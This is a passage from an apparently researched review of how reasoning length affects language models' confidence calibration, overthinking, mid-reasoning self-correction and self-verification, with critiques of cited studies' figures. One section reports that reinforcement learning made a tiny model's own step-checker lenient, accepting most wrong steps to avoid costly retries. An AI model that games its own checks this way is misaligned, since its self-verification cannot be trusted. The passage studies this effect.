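Removing the hedging phrases worsened ECE but improved AUROC. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. The hedges had lowered its confidence overall without helping it separate right answers from wrong ones.

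Yoon and colleagues also tried to extend the trend by adding "Wait," to the end of a finished chain of thought and making the model continue. Calibration did not reliably improve, and they concluded that the quality of thinking matters more than the quantity. This may be because a model tends to stop once it has run out of alternatives, so forcing it to continue raises few new doubts.

### The same question with a larger thinking budget

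Mei and colleagues varied the thinking budget of two models from early 2025, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used OpenAI's low, medium and high effort settings for o3-mini and gave Claude token budgets of roughly the same size. They warn in their abstract that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, but both accuracy and ECE improved on average across the five benchmarks.

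The results differed by benchmark. On GPQA's science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. If those are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their stated confidence also rose by about 5 points, and ECE improved only because accuracy rose faster. On StrategyQA, where accuracy was already high, little changed. SimpleQA tests obscure facts, and longer thinking can make a model more confident in a guess without supplying a fact it never learned. Accuracy there rose slightly, and ECE worsened by more than that.

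The warning about overconfidence is based mainly on questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On those, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. The increases therefore mean that both models stated more confidence in wrong answers, though only slightly more in Claude's case.

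This does not show that the models became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If confidence in right answers also rose by 7 points, the ranking of answers by confidence could stay the same. Mei and colleagues report calibration errors but not AUROC, which would measure that ranking. The selection also leaves out every wrong answer that longer thinking corrected.

Mei and colleagues also tested their second pass with o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. In this pass, a fresh copy of the model revises only the confidence. A neutral request to reconsider slightly increased average expected calibration error (ECE). Telling the model to look for flaws reduced ECE for o3-mini and R1, most of all on SimpleQA. But Claude became more overconfident, and the share of its answers with a stated confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled.

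An instruction to be critical could lower a model's confidence in every answer, which reduces ECE wherever the model is overconfident. The gains for o3-mini and R1 therefore may not mean that they found real flaws. The results on StrategyQA fit this explanation. The models were less overconfident there, and the most critical prompt, which also hid the model's earlier confidence, slightly increased average ECE.

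### Judging how sure the experts are

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, varied the budget much more finely but measured a different kind of confidence. They took 300 statements from reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence, and asked the model to predict the hidden labels. A model can be certain that the experts had low confidence in a claim, so the predicted label doesn't measure how sure the model is of its own answer.

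Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with budgets from 0 to 24,576 thinking tokens. Accuracy rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, fell to about 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. The early gain is ten statements out of 300, which could easily be chance.

The predicted labels also moved upward. On a scale that converts the four labels to numbers from 0 to 3, the model overestimated the scientists' confidence by 6% without thinking and by 21.3% with 384 tokens. On a second set, about how strongly experts believed that various substances cause cancer, the overestimate grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Longer thinking led Gemini to treat scientific claims as better established than the experts did. This distortion might carry over to the model's confidence in its own answers, but the experiment does not test that.

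Lacombe and colleagues argue that access to information matters more than reasoning, since letting Gemini 2.5 Flash search the web raised its accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3%. But the IPCC reports are public, so the searches may have returned the hidden labels themselves.

### Calibration drift in a small model

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) propose in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that calibration improves with more reasoning up to a critical budget, then worsens. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, an instruct model rather than a reasoning model, on 47 trick questions. They set the reasoning budget through prompts, which ranged from "answer directly" to an instruction to explore several approaches and check the work. They tested a larger Llama model only without reasoning.

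In their data, ECE rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with brief reasoning, then fell to 0.050 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.015 with the longest reasoning. This does not match the predicted pattern.

The figures also conflict with each other. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 49 percentage points without reasoning and by 24.5 points with the longest reasoning. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, yet the reported ECE values are far below it. If the gaps are correct, confidence rose by about 3 points between those two settings, while accuracy rose by 28, from 46.1% to 73.9%.

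The researchers could read both an answer and a confidence level in only 42% of the responses. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that a model may be more likely to give an unreadable response when it is unsure, so the readable ones may overstate its confidence. The study offers only weak evidence, and that evidence does not favour the claim that long reasoning inflates confidence.

### GPT-5.2 at its highest effort

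*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduces KalshiBench, which tests whether models can forecast real events. Its 300 yes-or-no questions come from the prediction market Kalshi and resolved after October 1, 2025, so the models could not have learned the outcomes in training. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort had the worst expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models tested, 0.395, compared with 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5. Nel concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration.

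KalshiBench can't support that conclusion, because it includes GPT-5.2 at only one effort level. The models also differ in their developers, training data and size, any of which could affect calibration.

GPT-5.2's score is probably too harsh as well. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer is "yes", so a model that is almost sure of "no" should give a low number, such as 5. GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have reported confidence in its own answer, so the benchmark scored a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

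Nel also reports an average confidence that avoids this problem by counting 5% for "yes" as 95% for "no". GPT-5.2 is overconfident on that measure, but it is not the most overconfident model.

| Model | Published ECE | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 |
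| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 |

When GPT-5.2's confidence was above 90%, its answers were right 72.3% of the time. The paper's most striking claim, that they were right only 33.7% of the time, rests on the same confusion, because 33.7% is the share of those questions that resolved "yes". The actual error rate of 27.7% is still far too high for answers given with more than 90% confidence.

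### What the length of a trace reveals

*The Cost of Reasoning* found that, in vision-language models prompted to reason, using more reasoning tokens was correlated with lower confidence. This held across several measures of confidence, after controlling for whether the answer was correct. If length itself inflated confidence, longer traces should have come with higher confidence.

This fits the idea that models write more when a question is hard for them. Controlling for correctness removes only part of the effect of difficulty, because two questions that a model gets right can still differ greatly in difficulty. The correlation therefore can't show what would happen if the model thought longer about the same question. It does suggest that users could treat trace length as a sign of difficulty, without asking the model for a confidence score.

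### How an early guess could lead to false confidence

A model may make confident errors because it settles on an answer early and then writes arguments for it. Mei and colleagues suggest that deeper reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought, and Nel suggests a form of confirmation bias. Neither tested the idea directly.

Hiremath and Hiremath turned it into a simple mathematical model. The language model picks a first hypothesis, all later text depends on that hypothesis, and confidence grows as supporting text accumulates. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the first hypotheses is wrong, the overconfidence at thinking budget $B$ is

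$$G(B) = (1-\varepsilon)\,G^{+}(B) + \varepsilon\,G^{-}(B)$$

$G^{+}$ is average confidence minus accuracy on questions where the first hypothesis was right, and $G^{-}$ is the same difference on questions where it was wrong. Suppose 40% of first hypotheses are wrong, and extra thinking raises confidence from 70% to 90% on every question without changing any answers. Then $G^{+}$ goes from −0.3 to −0.1 and $G^{-}$ from 0.7 to 0.9, so overconfidence across all questions grows from 0.10 to 0.30.

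The conclusion follows only because the mathematical model assumes that reasoning never replaces the first hypothesis. Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models revise their answers, and the 28-point rise in accuracy in their experiment suggests that this happens often.

There is better evidence that early guesses exist and affect later reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) had reasoning models answer each question 64 times without reasoning, to estimate each model's first guess. They measured how far those guesses were from the answer the model reached after reasoning normally. The guesses were usually poor. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's most common guess was right on 3.3% of the problems, whereas its reasoned answers were right on 76.7%.

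The models wrote more when their guess was far from their reasoned answer. On letter-counting, logic and competition mathematics problems, traces in the half with larger disagreements were 21% to 43% longer than in the other half. In one AIME problem, R1's first guess was about 20, and it kept rechecking after correctly working out 211. The models took about equally long to reach their first reasoned answer in both halves, so Dang and colleagues argue that the difference comes from the guess and not from harder questions.

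They also tested this by deleting the question from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B's input as soon as the model reached an answer in its chain of thought, so that whether it continued depended only on its own reasoning. This shortened the text after the first answer by 31% to 53%. In a separate experiment, training the model to make false first guesses increased overthinking, while training it to make accurate ones reduced it.

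These experiments concern the length of reasoning, not stated confidence, and they don't show that a wrong guess leads to a confident wrong answer. In the AIME example, the guess had nearly the opposite effect and kept the model from settling on the right answer. A confident wrong answer may be more likely when a wrong guess and wrong reasoning agree. If a model first guesses that there are 53 multiples of 3 or 5 up to 100, and its calculation also wrongly gives 53, no conflict prompts it to check further.

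### Token probabilities rise whether or not the answer is right

The best-tested explanation for inflated confidence applies to token probabilities. The final answer gets a high probability because it repeats a conclusion already reached in the chain of thought. *The Cost of Reasoning* tracked the final answer's probability through the traces of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, and found that it rose at almost the same rate for right and wrong answers.

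The researchers then masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recalculated the answer's probability on 3,900 OK-VQA questions, which combine an image with general knowledge. They measured how well confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one. The ratio was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 with it. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Most of the drop on these questions therefore came from the answer being visible in the reasoning, not from a loss of information about which answers were right.

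Whether reasoning helps or harms calibration depends on how researchers measure confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* tested four instruct models on four datasets, with and without a prompt to reason, giving 16 comparisons for each measure. The self-report was the probability the model assigned to "yes" when asked about its answer, not a number it wrote.

| Confidence measure | Average ECE without reasoning | Average ECE with reasoning | Comparisons in which ECE improved |
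|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.245 | 0.322 | 3 of 16 |
| Self-report | 0.341 | 0.327 | 10 of 16 |
| Consistency over 10 samples | 0.337 | 0.236 | 16 of 16 |

Higher accuracy can't explain all of the improvement in the calibration of consistency. On OK-VQA, reasoning lowered the accuracy of all four models but still improved the ECE of consistency for each. A likely reason is that separate chains of thought can lead to different answers when the model is unsure. Each answer may have a probability close to 1 given its own reasoning, but consistency still reflects the disagreement between them.

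On Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the task is to name the breed of a cat or dog, consistency's ECE improved for all four models, but it became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones for all four. The paper's description of consistency as robust under reasoning is fair for the other three datasets but overstates the results on this one.

The contrast was larger for the reasoning-trained model Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. On MathVista, its prediction rejection ratio was 0.011 for token probability and 0.767 for consistency, compared with 0.432 and 0.345 for the instruct version answering without reasoning. The ratio for self-reports was lower on all four datasets, which seems to contradict the gains in stated confidence that Yoon and colleagues found. But their models were text-only, four times as large, and wrote out a confidence level. If the vision-language model reasoned before saying "yes" or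 "no", the probability of "yes" may have had the same weakness as the probability of the answer.

### How often does overthinking spoil a right answer?

Overthinking is continued reasoning that adds length without improving the answer, or that makes it worse. A fall in accuracy gives the minimum share of answers that got worse. If accuracy falls by 10 percentage points when a model thinks longer about the same questions, at least 10% of its answers went from right to wrong. The share may be higher, because some wrong answers may have become right.

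| Study | Model and test | Shorter reasoning | Longer reasoning | Minimum share of answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | InternVL3-9B, OK-VQA | 54.3% (none) | 43.0% | 11.3% |
| *The Cost of Reasoning* | Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, OK-VQA | 57.9% (none) | 51.8% | 6.1% |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash, climate statements | 45.0% (64–192 tokens) | 35.7% (768 tokens) | 9.3% |
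| Dang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, KnowLogic | 29.3% (question removed) | 27.2% | 2.1% |
| Dang and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 66.7% (question removed) | 63.3% | 3.4% |

Dang and colleagues' results come closest to overthinking in the strict sense, because the model had already reached an answer before its reasoning was cut short. Most of the extra reflection was wasted, but it made little difference to accuracy and seldom did lasting harm. The drop on AIME 2024 was one problem out of 30, and the longer reasoning was about half a percentage point more accurate on the two letter-counting tests.

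The larger losses warrant more caution. OK-VQA expects an answer of one or two words, so some of the answers marked wrong after reasoning may only have been worded differently. The Gemini figures are the highest and lowest points of a sweep over many budgets, which exaggerates the difference. Both tests also depend mainly on knowledge, which reasoning can't supply. On MathVista, where the answer often has to be worked out, reasoning raised Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct's accuracy from 70.9% to 80.8%.

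Overall accuracy doesn't show how many answers changed in each direction. If longer thinking changes 15% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 13% from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 2 percentage points, even though more than a quarter of the answers changed. Measuring these changes requires counting the individual reflections that replace one answer with another.

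## When a model rechecks its answer mid-reasoning, how often does it catch an error?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me double-check" after they reach an answer, and many researchers take this as a sign that reinforcement learning has taught the models to detect their own errors. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) tested older models and found that, when asked to review their reasoning without outside feedback, they mostly failed to improve their answers and sometimes made them worse. Some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising.

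### Counting the reflections that change an answer

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined rechecking in eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning and four by distillation. Each model generated 3,427 chains of thought on problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, recorded each line in these chains that contained a candidate answer. Human reviewers checked 426 of the candidates and judged that 94% had been extracted correctly.

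A program then compared each candidate with the reference answer. The researchers treated the text between two successive candidates as one reflection and classified it by what happened to the answer.

| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Type of reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Neither |
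| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections confirmed the model's earlier answer, and in most cases less than 2% corrected a wrong one. Reflections took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, although the average token counts in the paper's appendix give a range of about 15% to 41%. They raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90% figure is partly due to how the extractor counted answers. It was instructed to record an answer every time it appeared, including restatements. If a model works out 53, recounts and gets 53 again, then writes "so the answer is 53", the extractor finds three candidates and therefore two reflections, even though the second involves no checking.

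### Why the share of repaired errors is more telling

A good checker should keep right answers, so a high share of confirmations is not evidence of failure. Suppose a model answers 100 problems, gets 80 right at first, and writes four reflections on each of the 100. If it later corrects 5 of the 20 wrong answers, only 1.25% of its 400 reflections are corrective, but it has fixed a quarter of its errors. Fixing all 20 would raise the corrective share to only 5%.

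A second model might get 40 first answers right and correct 5 of the other 60, or 8%. Its share of corrective reflections is again 1.25%, and its accuracy also rises by 5 points. Of these three measures, only the share of wrong first answers that end up right distinguishes the two models.

Kang and colleagues do not report the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, but their accuracy figures allow a net estimate, which is the rise in accuracy from first to final answer divided by the share of first answers that were wrong. The true share may be higher, because the net estimate subtracts correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones.

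| Model | Training | First answer right | Final answer right | Wrong first answers repaired, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 90.6% | 14% |
| Magistral-Small-2506 | Reinforcement learning | 82.0% | 85.0% | 17% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Reinforcement learning | 79.3% | 82.4% | 15% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | Reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 81.2% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 81.2% | 84.7% | 19% |
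| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 79.8% | 81.4% | 8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Distillation | 62.3% | 65.1% | 7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distillation | 61.5% | 64.4% | 8% |

Once these models had reached a wrong answer, they usually kept it or replaced it with another wrong one. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better than three of the four distilled ones, but the models differ in too many other ways to conclude much about the effect of the training.

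The averages combine very different results across benchmarks. The net share of repaired errors ranged from −3% to 9% on AIME 2024 and from 29% to 67% on the much easier MATH500. Models may well be better at catching their errors on easier problems, but answer-extraction mistakes could also explain part of the gap. AIME answers are whole numbers, while MATH500 answers can be expressions, which are easier to extract in the wrong form. Only 5% to 16% of first answers on MATH500 counted as wrong, so even a few misread answers would make up a large share of the apparent repairs.

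The models also rechecked more on easier problems, where they needed it less. They averaged 5.6 candidate answers per chain on MATH500 and 3.4 on AIME 2025. Magistral-Small had the widest gap, averaging 9.3 and 4.0.

Reflection still improves accuracy. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens, but its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%, an increase of about a quarter in wrong answers. They then trained a small classifier to predict from the question alone whether rechecking would help, and let the model continue to its third candidate on those questions. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and still saved 24.5% of the tokens.

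These figures exclude errors that a model catches before its first candidate answer. Suppose a model is counting the multiples of 3 or 5 from 1 to 100. If it plans to add 33 and 20, notices that the multiples of 15 appear in both lists, and only then writes 47, its first answer counts as correct. Much of a model's error detection could happen at this stage.

### Training on reflections mostly improves the first answer

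Kang and colleagues investigated why models trained on long, reflective traces do so well if reflections seldom fix anything. They took correct traces in which the right answer appeared more than six times and made six versions, cutting the traces after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each version, using 28 million training tokens each time.

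With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on six candidate answers per trace were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later reflections for only 0.3, although the models wrote about 5,600 more tokens of reflection per problem. With traces from DeepSeek-R1, first answers accounted for 2.65 points and reflections for 1.15. The researchers suggest that reflective traces show a model several ways to solve the same problem.

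This experiment is a limited test of correction because traces that repeat the right answer more than six times consist largely of confirmations and give a model few corrections to imitate. A second experiment therefore varied the share of training problems whose trace contained a successful correction, from 0% to 100%. As that share rose, the chance that a wrong candidate was followed by a right one showed no upward trend, staying between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen.

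Both experiments used supervised training. To study reinforcement learning, Kang and colleagues compared two models trained that way with the models they started from. In MiroMind-M1-RL-7B, reinforcement learning raised first-answer accuracy by 7.7 points and the contribution of reflections by 0.1 points. In the 32-billion-parameter version, which started from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the gains were 4.6 and 0.3 points. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improves the first attempt.

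That conclusion holds for accuracy, but it slightly understates how much checking improved. Better first answers leave fewer errors to repair, so a similar gain from reflection repairs a larger share of them. If first-answer accuracy rose from 60% to 67.7% while the gain from reflection rose from 3.0 to 3.1 points, the net share of errors repaired would rise from 7.5% to 9.6%. First answers may also have improved partly because the models learned to catch errors earlier.

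### The same error in the model's own words and in someone else's

A model can miss an error because it lacks the knowledge to recognize it or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own response, which the model then continues. If the model corrects the error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge can't explain why it missed the error in its own response.

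The benchmark has three parts. One contains 286 trivial questions, such as 1 + 1, with the answer given as 3. Another contains 1,313 GSM8K problems in which GPT-4.1 planted reasoning errors. The third contains 448 harder mathematics problems with mistakes that language models really made. The "blind spot" compares accuracy in the two conditions:

$$\text{Blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{user}}}$$

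Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is how often the model reaches the right answer when the error is in its own output, and $A_{\text{user}}$ is how often it does so when the error is in the user's message. A value of 0 means the error's location makes no difference, and 1 means the model never corrects its own output.

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average by 89.3%, to about 7%.

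| Test set | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's own output | Own output followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

"But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but had not done so.

Part of the blind spot may come from where the error appears in the conversation. A model is always expected to reply to a user's message, but it can stop after its own complete answer, as it does in Tsui's example with 1 + 1. Adding "Wait" makes stopping there unnatural. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of who made the error from that of its position.

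### How reasoning models did

Tsui compared six reasoning models with counterparts that do not reason at length. The reasoning models had small blind spots, and some were negative, meaning those models corrected errors in their own output more often than errors in a user's message. When the error was in their own output, the reasoning models reached the right answer in 71% to 91% of cases, averaged over the three test sets, compared with 5% to 57% for the counterparts. Adding "Wait" raised the counterparts to between 70% and 90%, nearly matching the reasoning models.

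Four of the six pairs compared a Qwen3 model with thinking on to the same model with thinking off. Qwen3-32B recovered from 89.4% of the planted errors with thinking on and from 4.5% with it off, so it used little of what it had learned in training about correcting errors when thinking was off.

These correction rates are much higher than the 7% to 19% in *First Try Matters*, but the two tests use different kinds of errors. Tsui mostly plants errors in problems that the models can solve. Errors in a model's own chain of thought occur where it has already failed, and the gap in knowledge that caused them may also keep it from noticing them. Tsui's test of natural errors supports this explanation. Three instruct models with 7 to 8 billion parameters corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own earlier mistakes when these were presented in a user's message. At least in these small models, making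 the mistakes appear to be the user's left most of them uncorrected.

High scores on planted errors may also overstate how well a model detects mistakes. Every test item contains an error, so a model that re-solved every problem would score well without detecting anything, and its score would be the same if it also wrote "wait" after correct answers. QwQ-32B began its response to an error in its own output with "Wait" in 77% of the harder mathematics problems, but the benchmark has no matching set of correct answers to show how often it would do so when there was no error.

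Kang and colleagues compared models' first and final answers in 40 combinations of model and benchmark. The final answers were less accurate in only three, and the largest drop was 2.1 points. This suggests that continuing to reason after a right answer seldom does lasting harm, which agrees with the small losses from overthinking that Dang and colleagues measured.

### Why models overlook their own errors

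Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. People usually write example responses for instruct models without mistakes or second thoughts. In datasets of these responses, the median example contains no words like "Wait" or "Hmm", compared with 30 and 170 in two large datasets of reasoning traces.

To test this explanation, he fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces. Its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the GSM8K problems, the share of its own errors that it corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model probably learned a general habit of re-examining its output. However, the share of errors in the user's message that it corrected fell from 65.2% to 55.6% on the same problems.

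Such data could explain why distilled models recheck their answers, but it does not show how much reinforcement learning contributes. Tsui suggests that rewarding correct final answers also encourages traces with errors and corrections. The benchmark does not test this, because it does not compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

He also looked for a mechanism inside two small instruct models. He measured the average difference between their activations when the error was in their own output and when it was in the user's message. Then, as the model processed its own error, he shifted its activations towards those for an error in the user's message. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this raised the correction rate on the GSM8K problems from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size reached only 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the activations in that direction,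 so it seems to work differently.

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation in which the blind spot appears when small disturbances grow over successive generation steps. Their account of why "Wait" works is unconvincing. They calculate a minimum strength that such a word needs, but that minimum is zero or negative exactly where they say the blind spot occurs, so any word should remove it. Their example of the effect of "Wait" is also a case in which their theory predicts no blind spot.

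### Reinforcement learning can make a checker more lenient

Long chains of thought make it hard to see whether reinforcement learning improves the checks themselves. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied this in tiny models with 1 to 16 million parameters, which they trained from scratch to multiply whole numbers or solve Sudoku puzzles. The model marked each step as right or wrong before moving on, and retried any step it marked wrong.

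The models first learned to mark steps as right or wrong from correctly labelled examples. They then trained with GRPO, using a 0/1 reward for the final answer. An exact checker measured the share of wrong steps they accepted (false acceptance) and the share of right steps they rejected (false rejection).

The table shows the results for the 4-million-parameter model on hard multiplication problems, with a single mark per step.

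| | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed steps that were right | 77.6% | 89.9% |
| False acceptance | 2.4% | 55.5% |
| False rejection | 23.6% | 1.8% |
| Final accuracy without checking | 56.9% | 73.6% |
| Final accuracy with checking | 62.2% | 77.0% |

After GRPO, the model was much better at multiplication but much worse at spotting wrong steps. It had rejected nearly all wrong steps before GRPO, and afterwards it accepted more than half of them. The gain in final accuracy from checking fell from 5.3 points to 3.4. Someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the decline in error detection.

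Across the models and tasks, false rejection fell by more than 5 points in 25 cases, but false acceptance rose in 20 of those. A better checker would have reduced both kinds of mistake. Yu and colleagues call the observed change an "optimistic bias".

The incentive comes from the cost of retrying. With $\mu$ for the chance that a proposed step is right, $e_+$ for false acceptance and $e_-$ for false rejection, the chance that the model accepts a step is

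$$\mu(1-e_-) + (1-\mu)\,e_+$$

For the model in the table, the share of attempts accepted rises from about 60% to 94%, so the average number of attempts per accepted step falls from about 1.7 to 1.1. Yu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited attempts, checking improves accuracy whenever $e_+ + e_-$ is below 1, and that reducing either kind of mistake improves it further. But training allows only a limited number of attempts, and rejecting correct steps uses them up. Leniency is also easy to learn, because the model only has to mark steps "right" more often.

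They confirmed the role of false rejections by replacing the model's marks with those of an artificial checker whose error rates they controlled. The model could choose whether to use it. The false acceptance rate stayed at 10%. GRPO increased checking to 59.8% of steps when the false rejection rate was also 10%, but the model stopped checking when that rate was 40%. More frequent checking can therefore mean that checking increases reward during training, even if the model hasn't become better at it.

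These models use no natural language and learned to check from labelled examples, whereas large models pick up much of their rechecking from ordinary text and reasoning traces. Yu and colleagues say that researchers still need to establish whether the result carries over to large models. It does show that rewarding right answers can raise accuracy while error detection gets worse. *First Try Matters* could not have revealed this pattern in large models, because it counts changes of answer and not the steps a model wrongly accepts.

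## Does learning to solve problems teach a model to judge its own solutions?

The tiny models that Yu and colleagues trained became better at multiplication and worse at spotting wrong steps. To test larger models, researchers give a model a problem and a finished solution and ask it whether the solution is correct. In most such tests, training a model to solve problems does little to help it judge its own solutions, although it can help it judge other models' solutions. Rewarding a model for correct verdicts works better, at least in mathematics.

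### Why the share of correct verdicts misleads

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems and then judges its own solutions. If it calls every solution correct, 90% of its verdicts are right, but it finds no errors. A second judge rejects 8 of the 10 wrong solutions and also 18 of the 90 correct ones. Only 80% of its verdicts are right, but it is far more useful for finding errors.

Researchers therefore report false acceptance (wrong solutions accepted) and false rejection (right solutions rejected) separately, as Yu and colleagues did for single steps.

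| Judge | Correct verdicts | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls everything correct | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Rejects 8 wrong and 18 right solutions | 80% | 20% | 20% |

On hard problems, a model can score well at judging its own solutions by calling them all wrong. *FABSVer* (Pan, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 1.5-billion-parameter model gave correct verdicts on 91.7% of its own solutions to AIME 2024. The model solved 4.6% of those problems, so calling every solution wrong would have scored 95.4%.

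### Models trained only to solve or only to judge

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 instruct models, both with 1,000 steps of GRPO on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one version, the solver, for correct answers. The other version, the judge, assessed its own solutions and earned a reward only for correct verdicts.

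The researchers then had each model judge solutions written by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to judge solutions improved their verification at all three sizes. Training them to solve problems made almost no difference to verification at 1.5 billion parameters and made it worse at 3 billion, but at 7 billion it helped nearly as much as training them to judge. Chen and colleagues claim that better solving does not bring matching gains in verification, but the largest model is an exception. Three models are too few to tell whether size is the reason.

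Chen and colleagues do not report what share of the judged solutions were correct, so the percentages are hard to interpret. In Kang and colleagues' tests on other mathematics problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 64.4% of its final answers right. If the share was similar here, calling every solution correct would have scored about 64%, and only the two trained 7B versions would clearly have beaten that.

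A voting test gives more direct evidence about a model's own solutions. The test chose each 1.5B model's final answer by a vote among its sampled answers, with and without the model's own verdicts on them. Including the verdicts raised the judge-trained model's accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on MATH500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench. For the solver-trained model, the changes were −1.2 and +0.2 points. The judge-trained model's verdicts therefore contained some useful information, but the gains were small.

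### Why judging practice might improve solving

The judge-trained models solved about as many problems as the solver-trained ones and wrote less. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model size | Solver-trained: accuracy | Solver-trained: tokens | Judge-trained: accuracy | Judge-trained: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 1,604 | 21.7% | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5% | 3,273 | 29.5% | 1,936 |
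| 7B | 38.9% | 4,458 | 38.4% | 1,152 |

One likely reason is that a judge with no answer key often has to work through the problem, so judging is also practice at solving. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the judge-trained models recognise when their reasoning has probably gone wrong and check only then. As evidence, they used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and had the models continue from there. The judge-trained model reached the right answer more often than the solver-trained or untrained model. But a model that re-solves the problem would also recover from a planted mistake, so the result fits both explanations.

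The solver-trained model was sometimes easy to match. At 1.5 billion parameters, majority voting on four of the benchmarks averaged about 23% accuracy both before and after solver training, compared with 25% after judge training.

The shorter answers may not carry over to larger models. In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained several versions of the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. On AIME 2024, the version trained only to judge averaged 22,400 tokens, slightly more than the 21,800 of the version trained only to solve. Their accuracies were again similar, at 87.0% and 86.3%. Answers became much shorter only when the model was trained first to judge and then to solve, which gave 89.0% accuracy with 12,900 tokens.

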